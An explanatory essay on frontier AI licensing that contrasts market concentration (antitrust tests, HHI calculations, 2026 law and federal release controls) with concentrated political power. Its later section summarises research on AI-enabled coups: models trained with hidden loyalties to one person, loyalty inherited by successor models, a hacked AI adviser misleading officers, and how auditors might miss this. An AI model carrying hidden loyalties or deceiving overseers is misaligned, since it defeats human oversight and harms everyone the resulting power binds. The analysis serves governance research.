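# Market concentration and the concentration of political power through frontier AI: which one does licensing affect?

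## The two worries and what a licence is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains such models, and there are few of these developers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. It also counts other American firms, such as Meta and Microsoft, and Chinese firms, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as frontier developers. People have two different worries about this small group, and they call both of them "concentration".

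Suppose a hospital relies on one developer's AI model. The developer doubles the price, and the hospital pays because no other model on sale is good enough. The hospital can still complain to a competition authority, wait for a rival model or do without. Now suppose a state governor loses a court case and ignores the ruling. The governor can do this because AI systems do the work that civil servants would have refused to do. The people of the state can no longer rely on the court to protect them from the governor.

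The developer that overcharges the hospital has market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing its customers. Market power tends to go with market concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a defined market. Economists usually measure concentration with a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Firms in a concentrated market don't always have market power, since three firms may share a whole market and still undercut one another. Where a firm does have market power, it harms its customers, who pay too much or get a worse product, and any rivals it has shut out.

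The governor's case is an example of concentrated political power, where a few people can coerce others or decide matters for society without answering to courts, voters or legislatures. This can happen without any sale, if the state trains its own model, or with a model the state bought at a fair price in a crowded market. It harms everyone the decisions bind, including people who have never used an AI product.

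Political influence is weaker than political power. It is the ability to sway public decisions by lobbying, donations, expertise or persuasion, while others still make the decision. A developer that talks a legislature into a tax break has influence. Taxpayers lose money, but the legislature can repeal the break next year and voters can replace the legislators. Rich firms nearly always have some influence. Whether a firm's market power also amounts to a degree of political power in a given case depends on who could still refuse the firm.

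### What a licence does

Licensing is a rule that forbids an activity without an authority's permission. In 1552, for example, the English Parliament required licences for alehouses to control disorder in them (Tom Wheeler, *Licensing AI is not the answer*, Brookings, 2024). Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. He describes a licence as excluding everyone who does not hold one and imposing duties on everyone who does.

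People confuse several other kinds of rule with licensing. A transparency law requires developers to publish or report information but lets them proceed without permission. Registration requires a developer to put its name and some facts on file. From January 2027, for example, Illinois will require large developers to have a disclosure statement on file with a state agency, according to a summary by the government-technology vendor Carahsoft. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after its model has caused it. A House Democrat's draft bill would make lawsuits over such harm easier to bring, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

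Licensing differs from the other rules in that a developer with a finished model must wait for permission to release it. Under the other rules, the developer can release the model the same day, provided it has done its paperwork and accepts that it may have to pay later.

A power to block is most similar to a licence, but the two have different effects when the regulator does nothing. If the regulator is overworked, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, whereas a model that the regulator only has the power to block can be released.

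A government can attach a licence to any of four things:

- The developer. The company itself needs permission to operate, as a bank does, and can lose it.
- A training run. Permission comes before the computers start. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed something near this, a government power to block risky training.
- Internal use of a finished model. Developers put new models to work on their own research before they sell them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, looks at proposals to make them evaluate an internal model before it helps to build its successor. He finds the idea practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough.
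- Public release. The developer may train the model and use it in-house, but needs permission before outsiders get it.

These choices matter a good deal for the two worries. A developer that is refused a release licence cannot sell its model, which changes the market at once, but it still has the model and can use it.

### The 2023 proposal

The present debate goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would hold developers to safety standards and could revoke their licences. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

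Companies rarely ask the government for a rule that could shut them down, and critics suspected a motive. Wheeler, writing for Brookings, charged that protection from competitors must matter to the people proposing the licence. The charge has two parts, entrenchment and regulatory capture. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that existing firms have over challengers because of rules or costs rather than better products. Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator or its rules toward the interests of the firms it regulates.

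Wheeler saw both capture and entrenchment at the FCC. Broadcast licences originally came with expectations about diversity of voices, competition and fairness, and the industry got the government to weaken or drop them, which is capture. The licences also entrenched their holders by giving them near-monopolies. Wheeler adds that this economic power became political power, which the licensees used for their own benefit. By the definitions above, though, he is describing influence, because the broadcasters asked and public officials gave way.

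Congress never created the agency Altman proposed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed while lighter ones, close to what developers already did, became law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

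### The law in December 2026

No statute in the United States or the European Union requires developers in general to get permission before they train, use or release a frontier model. Three American states have passed statutes on frontier AI, all of them transparency laws.

California came first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. It requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. It closely follows the Californian law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

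Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the two size thresholds that all three laws use. A model counts as a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In Illinois, the operation count includes later fine-tuning and the revenue includes that of affiliated companies, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The revenue threshold matters for entrenchment because a start-up that trains a frontier model on investors' money avoids the heavier duties until its revenue passes $500 million a year. Only a handful of models have passed the computing threshold so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200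 by 2030.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Legislators in the other two states included outside evaluation in earlier versions of their bills but later removed it, according to CSIS. Large developers in Illinois must also address risks from internal use in their published frameworks, according to the synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois law relies on yearly audits and published reports and does not require approval before each release. Carahsoft puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a firm above the revenue threshold.

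The argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which rules work. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, with companies designing their own safeguards and disclosing the reasons for them, and public bodies checking the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

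The dangers these laws address, according to CSIS's comparison, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control, and loss of control over AI. The laws define a catastrophe as something on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither kind of concentration is on the list, so a developer could corner the market, or help an official ignore a court, without necessarily triggering any duty to report.

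The heavier duties in the European Union's AI Act begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can add individual smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary code of practice that fills in the details also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are more closely related to political power than anything in the state laws. CSIS does not list approval before release among these duties.

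### Federal testing before release

The American federal government's position is harder to describe because its actions in 2026 have not matched its written policy. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of an executive order that would allow such models to be released only after they were proven safe.

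The order that President Trump signed on 2 June is milder. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with five developers to evaluate their models before release.

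Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department's letter required export licences for both models, the first time export controls had been applied to the trained parameters of AI models. The directive cut off non-US citizens, but its effect was wider. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

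On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The analysis firm Stratfor reports that, on the same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. OpenAI got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the right, both call this a de facto licensing system. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, in a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The critics are right about Mythos and Fable in June, since an export licence is a licence, even if it covered two named models and not the industry. GPT-5.6 is a less clear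 case. OpenAI agreed to a request, and the claim that it had no real choice is a reasonable inference from what had just happened to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the rule that now applies. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October, with even the range of models it covers unclear.

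The next federal step was an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and they have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so missing the deadline would not break the law.

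Congress has bills that would change this, but none had passed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, with approval required before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

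## How concentration in the AI market is measured

In the United States, control of the AI market by one developer is a matter for antitrust law, the general law against monopolies and restraints of trade. The state laws on frontier AI do not address it. The people who apply antitrust law work in a fairly fixed order. They define a market, measure each firm's share of it and combine the shares into an index. They then look at prices, profit margins and the entry of new firms, and finally at what the leading firms did to get or keep their position.

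### What the law forbids

A company can be the only seller in its market without breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to monopolise, which the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) requires both monopoly power in a defined market and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power. Growth through a better product, business skill or luck does not count. This rule protects the incentive to compete, because developers would have less reason to build a better model if they could be punished for winning every customer with it. A high price is not an offence in itself either, so the developer that doubled the hospital's bill may have acted lawfully.

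The rule for mergers is stricter. Under the Clayton Act, a court can stop a merger that will probably reduce competition substantially, even before prices rise. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce this rule but seldom use it. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Mergers*, counts 32 challenges in the 2024 fiscal year, while the United States has 15,000 to 25,000 mergers a year.

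Courts mostly judge harm by the consumer welfare standard, under which a merger or business practice is harmful if it leaves buyers worse off, through higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. Losses to rivals don't count unless buyers suffer too. Earlier, in *Brown Shoe* (1962), as Hovenkamp recounts, the Supreme Court condemned a merger because the merged shoe company could undercut independent shops. By 1986 the Court had reversed its position. A meat packer complained that a competitor's purchase of another plant would lower the competitor's costs and prices, and the Court held that blocking a merger for lowering prices would defeat the purpose of antitrust law.

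How firmly the consumer welfare standard governs mergers is still in dispute. The Supreme Court has not decided a merger case on its merits since 1975, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) says only that some lower courts have read the Clayton Act as mainly about economic welfare. *The Draft Merger Guidelines* (2023), a critique of the agencies' approach, goes further and cites many binding appeals-court decisions that apply the standard to mergers. Some people would also use antitrust law against large firms because of their influence on government, as Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) mentions, but the standard gives that reason no weight.

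### From a market to an index

Calculating a market share requires first defining the market. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition* describes the usual tool, the hypothetical monopolist test. The agency imagines that one company owns every product in a group. If that company could profitably raise the price of at least one of them by a small but significant amount, usually 5 percent, the group is a market. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow, and the agency adds the products those customers would switch to.

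Suppose every frontier model sells for $100 a month and costs $40 a month to run. A company that owned them all would make $60 per customer, or $65 if it raised the price by 5 percent. The increase raises profit unless more than about 7.7 percent of customers leave. If 5 percent of customers would switch to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the increase still raises profit, so frontier models are a market of their own. If 20 percent would switch, open-weight models belong in the market too.

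The test also works for products without a price, such as a free chatbot, because the agencies can ask about a decline in quality instead. They can also define a market around one group of customers if sellers could charge that group more. A defence ministry that is not allowed to use foreign models could be in a narrower market than a student who is willing to use any model. At this stage the agencies consider only which alternatives customers could switch to, and leave the question of whether a new firm might enter until later.

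The next step is to measure market shares, which can differ greatly depending on the unit used. Suppose two developers each process half of all text, and one charges a tenth of the other's price. The cheaper developer has 50 percent of the market by usage but about 9 percent by revenue. Good figures of either kind are scarce for AI models, and the OECD's brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says that data on market shares is difficult to obtain.

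Once the shares are known, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is easy to calculate: square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. Take an invented market in which five developers have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest developer here makes 30 percent of the sales but contributes 40 percent of the index. The index ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is 4.4 for this market.

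*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2023 defines a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either the market is highly concentrated or the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of it. The rise is twice the product of the two firms' shares, so in the invented market a merger of the two smallest developers would add 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 points, and any other merger would add more. The agencies could therefore presume that any merger between these five is illegal, and the companies would have to show otherwise.

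These thresholds still apply. The agencies used a threshold of 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500, which the invented market would not have reached. They returned to 1,800 in 2023 under President Biden. In February 2025 the new Republican chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 guidelines were still in effect, and Hovenkamp was treating them as the government's guidelines in August 2026. Ferguson's decision annoyed some conservatives and libertarians. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* argues that the guidelines abandon consumer welfare for an outdated approach based on market shares. The thresholds guide the agencies' decisions about mergers, so without a merger, even an HHI of 9,000 has no legal effect on its own.

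### Prices, entry and conduct

A high HHI doesn't show that anyone has market power. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration across the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. The index is also only weakly related to prices. According to Hovenkamp, studies of completed mergers find that prices fall almost as often as they rise, even in concentrated markets.

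The agencies also look at prices and margins directly. They need both because a developer's market power can grow while its prices fall. If the price of a model drops by 80 percent while the cost of running it drops by 90 percent, the developer keeps more of each dollar of revenue. Entry matters because it limits a leading firm's market power. A developer with 70 percent of sales can't overcharge for long if a rival can build an equally good model within a year and customers can switch to it easily.

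Finally, competition authorities look at firms' conduct, which decides whether there is an offence in a monopolisation case. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the standard economic analysis of the market for AI models, gives examples. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that investors in its new funding round not invest in its rivals. Earlier that year Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid it $650 million for a licence. The deal was not formally a merger, but the authorities took an interest because it might have been a takeover in disguise.

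The OECD adds a newer concern, that a developer may give its most capable model only to selected companies, giving them an advantage over rivals in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April put companies without access at this disadvantage, although its stated purpose was safety. Agreements between rivals are a separate offence and can be illegal even when none of the firms is dominant.

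### Chips, cloud, models and applications

The AI market is a stack of several markets. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, distinguishes four layers. Chips do the calculations, cloud companies rent out computers full of chips, developers train models on those computers, and other firms build applications on the models. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for several markets in this stack, using 2025 figures for chips and cloud computing and July 2026 figures for the use of models. The table adds the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI.

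| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
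| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, but a firm with 86 percent contributes 7,396 points alone.

Measured concentration therefore depends on how the market is defined. The chip market is close to a monopoly, while the model market falls below the 1,800 line. Applications have no single figure, and one would mean little because many applications don't compete with each other. A radiologist would not replace a tool for reading X-rays with a coding assistant after a price increase, for example. Each use needs its own market definition, because one firm could dominate a particular use even while thousands of firms sell AI applications.

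There is some reason to doubt the low figure for models. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so it leaves out everyone who subscribes to a chatbot or buys directly from a developer. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Chinese open-weight models, which are often cheap, received about 66 percent of the activity there in July 2026, compared with 33 percent for models from American developers. An index based on revenue could therefore be quite different. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and also reports an even lower one, about 490 in 2025, based on how many frontier models each developer produced. That count includes 164 models for the year and gives an obscure model the same weight as a very popular one.

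The HHI would also be higher for customers who won't or can't buy from some countries. In the invented market, suppose the developers with 25 and 15 percent are Chinese and an American hospital can't use them. The other three then have 50, 33 and 17 percent of the remaining market, and the HHI rises from 2,250 to about 3,890. The actual HHI for frontier models, counted by the developer's country, rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

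Links between firms also make concentration harder to measure. At the end of 2023, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's own products had 39 percent of the market for generative AI and Microsoft's had 30 percent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. The two contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if counted as separate firms and 4,761 if counted as one. Alphabet and Amazon, which both sell cloud computing, have both invested in Anthropic. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers may see several models on offer that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip company.

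In an extremely concentrated market, the danger may be losing supply more than paying higher prices. China produces about 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep rise in its price would hardly matter. But manufacturers can't make these chips without it, and in 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu concludes that the most concentrated layers are mostly out of reach of American antitrust law because foreign firms or states control them.

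### Why few firms train frontier models

A developer pays most of its costs before it sells anything. Korinek and Vipra distinguish the large fixed cost of training a model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each kind of use, and the low cost of answering each request. This cost structure creates economies of scale. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year to run for each customer. To break even in the first year, the developer needs $110 from each customer if it has 10 million customers, but only $20 if it has 100 million. A smaller rival with an equally good model can't match the $20 price without losing money.

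There are also economies of scope, meaning it is cheaper to serve many kinds of customer with one model than to build a separate model for each. The same model can correct a letter, find a bug in a program and give health advice. Its developer can spread the cost of training over all these uses, while a firm that serves only lawyers has to recover the whole cost from them.

The fixed cost has also been growing fast. Over 15 years, leading developers increased the computing power used to train their models about fourfold a year, while their spending on it grew only about threefold a year because chips became cheaper. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, though they expect the growth to slow as training takes up more of the economy.

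Differences in access to data and talent make the market more likely to concentrate in a few firms. Companies such as Google hold search records, emails and videos that nobody else can collect. Newcomers also find it harder to collect data from the open web than the first developers did, since 79 percent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs by 2024. They can train on text generated by other models instead, but this takes more computing power. Skilled researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for the most interesting work, so the firms with the most chips find it easier to hire them.

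Despite these reasons to expect concentration, no monopoly has emerged so far. In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. A little over a year later, 16 developers had produced better models than the original GPT-4. One was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which reached the top three within 17 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit.

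Fierce price competition is very good for customers, but it can't easily last in an industry with huge fixed costs. A developer whose prices only cover its running costs never earns back the cost of training. Without patient investors or income from another business, it must eventually leave the market or sell itself, so the competition could end up reducing the number of developers.

### The evidence of 2026

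The clearest sign of competition is the fall in prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), finds a much steeper fall of about 13-fold a year in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Part of the gap probably arises because Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, while the OECD's index covers the language-model market as a whole.

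Neither figure is conclusive evidence about market power. Better chips and software would lower costs, and to some extent prices, even under a monopoly. Customers' bills may also rise while prices fall, because AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and process far more text than chatbots do.

New firms have entered too. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but most of them don't threaten the leaders. A better measure is the number of developers that offer the best available performance at some price, which rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Individual models usually keep such a position for only a few months. A developer can also qualify with a cheap model of modest ability, so fewer than eight may compete to sell the strongest model. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that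 a few large sellers dominate it.

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A customer who is content with a model a few months behind the best can therefore run one without paying its developer for access, or buy access from any of several hosting companies.

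This limit is weaker for customers who need the best model or can't use a Chinese one. It also depends on developers continuing to release their models for free. Korinek and Vipra attribute Meta's decision to release its Llama models to its late start and its advertising income, and such reasons can change.

The strongest evidence for a lasting oligopoly is the scale of investment. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. That forecast is already out of date, since in October Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). A newcomer can rent computers instead of matching this investment, but it rents them from companies that sell competing models or own part of a competitor.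 Those companies can decide whom to serve first when chips are scarce. The OECD also expects integrated firms to cope better with rising energy costs.

The three largest cloud providers held 74 percent of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD, and 63 percent in 2025, according to Akimitsu. These figures may not be comparable because they come from different sources, but neither suggests that one firm controls the market. The chip market is more concentrated. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and one firm had 86 percent of the market for accelerators in 2025, which is little better for buyers.

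On this evidence, the market for frontier models is an oligopoly in which firms still compete hard. Falling prices and frequent changes of leader are signs that no developer has much lasting market power yet, but the spending figures are a reason to doubt that this will continue. Market power is easiest to demonstrate among chip suppliers, which a licence for frontier models would not regulate directly.

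## How control of frontier AI could become coercive or unaccountable power

A chip company with 86 percent of its market can overcharge its customers, but it can't have them arrested. Rulers need police officers to make arrests, and those officers can refuse. Every ruler depends on other people's cooperation in this way. The main worry about AI and political power is that AI could free current or aspiring rulers from that dependence.

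### The people who can refuse

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the capital, officials to run the ministries and technicians to keep the phones working. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to take over a country, starts from this dependence. It notes that even dictators need supporters. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and outside mature democracies a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

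Using AI in place of people could make it much less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order. Suppose an order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model also has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that none of them refuses is close to 95 percent, because copies with the same training will mostly respond in the same way. These numbers are only an illustration, since real people influence one another and a single refusal doesn't always stop a plot. The similarity between copies can also work against a plotter, because if the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders reliably, every copy will refuse.

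Forethought considers AI systems that outperform top human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 it described such systems as far more advanced than any that existed then. It identifies three things that would make a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A system is "loyal" in this sense if its developers have trained it to put the wishes of one person or a small group ahead of everyone else's.

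### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

This path to power begins with ordinary automation, such as an army buying autonomous robots because a rival has them, or a ministry replacing its clerks to save money. The head of state then insists that the new systems follow presidential orders, which sounds reasonable because the head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, possibly including orders to stage a coup.

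A slower version would not require robots. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could examine the tax returns of every donor to the opposition and prosecute each mistake. Every prosecution might be lawful. AI would have replaced the officials who would once have objected to the list of names or leaked it. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

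The path can fail early because much of it depends on public decisions. A legislature can refuse to fund the robots, a court can rule against them, and officers can object while they still have their jobs. An army can also give each officer command of only a few machines, so that a coup would still need the cooperation of many officers.

Designing the machines is a harder problem. To stop a coup, a military AI system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insists that an order is legal. Few commanders would want a weapon that can do this, since it might also refuse a lawful order during a war. The military systems of 2025 followed instructions and left legal judgments to human operators. If armies keep that design while replacing the operators, they will lose the operators' check on illegal orders. A war scare would make this more likely, because armies would have less time for testing.

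### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the ministry that bought it but works for someone else. Legislators and journalists can't argue about that loyalty, as they could if a system openly put the president first, because they don't know it exists. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading developer, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government.

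A person trying to gain coercive power through frontier AI would first need enough control over a developer to make the models it uses internally loyal to that person. Those models would help build later ones and pass on the loyalty. The armed forces would eventually buy systems that had inherited it, and the person could use those systems in a crisis.

A plan to give a model hidden goals fails if someone notices at any stage. Researchers have built such models as demonstrations, but in 2025 Forethought judged that kind of deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought it would be hard to corrupt a prominent model without colleagues finding out. This protection would weaken if AI systems replaced most of those colleagues. Outside auditors might not make up for the loss, because their AI could be weaker than that of the company they were auditing.

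A government can protect itself to some extent by buying from several developers and using one developer's models to check another's. This only works if the developers are independent of each other. If three robot manufacturers all use the same AI model to design their products, a hidden loyalty in that model could end up in all three companies' robots.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the strongest AI, is the most relevant of the three dangers to a debate about market concentration. It can arise even if the government doesn't use AI.

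Forethought expects access to the best models to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers could fall because training gets more expensive, because one developer uses its AI to speed up research and leaves rivals behind, or because a government merges the developers for security. Access could also narrow inside the leading developer. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees need the best model, and security rules may bar the others from using it. A chief executive or a president may still be able to demand unrestricted use.

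These few people would have a very large workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system with human-level abilities. Because the copies would work day and night, about five times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate makes the large assumption that the AI needs no more computation than the human brain.

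Such an AI workforce could take control of automated weapons by exploiting flaws in their software. It could design new weapons and have robots build them in secret. It could also help a politician win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and time each step so that opponents react too late. In one scenario, the government tries to break up a company as a monopoly after it has automated its staff and built a huge industrial base. The chief executive responds by ordering the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

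All of this depends on keeping the lead. If a rival has a similar model, defenders can use it to find and repair the same software flaws. The secret army looks like the weakest of these routes, because an AI system may design a drone quickly, but someone still has to supply the metal, motors and explosives. Forethought replies that full automation would make secrecy much easier, since no human workers could report what they had seen. That is true inside the factory, but it is less clear that automation would hide the power lines and deliveries outside. Political strategy needs no factory, but voters would also hear from other candidates with their own, perhaps weaker, AI advisers.

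### Company leaders, heads of state and officers

A company leader has the models but no soldiers and no right to give orders to the public. The government can send police to the data centre if it learns of a coup plot, so the leader needs secrecy above all. A head of state already has soldiers and legal authority, but people can refuse orders and courts and legislators can object, so an obedient AI workforce would be very useful. Senior officers have little claim to govern and command only part of the armed forces, so they need the rest to stand aside. Forethought imagines a group of officers who hack the AI adviser that most of their colleagues use, so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support.

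A measure against one of these groups can therefore help another. Suppose a government fears the chief executives and takes over all frontier development. No chief executive can then misuse the best model, but the president may have exclusive access to it, and no independent developer is left to check it for hidden loyalties. Forethought advises against merging development in this way unless other risks make it necessary.

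### Power without a coup

A developer can also acquire power over the public by choosing its customers. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security. Anyone with the model could use it to repair or attack much of the world's software.

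Anthropic first gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organisations in power, water and healthcare. For eight weeks, most water companies therefore lacked access to the best tool in existence for finding flaws in their systems, while a large bank could use it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools.

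Restricting the model was sensible, since a general release would also have helped attackers, and Anthropic discussed the model with the American government. But a few people at a private company still decided which hospitals and power grids could protect themselves first. No law set out how they should choose, and an organisation they turned down had no legal right to the model. This is a mild form of unaccountable power, though it involved no coercion.

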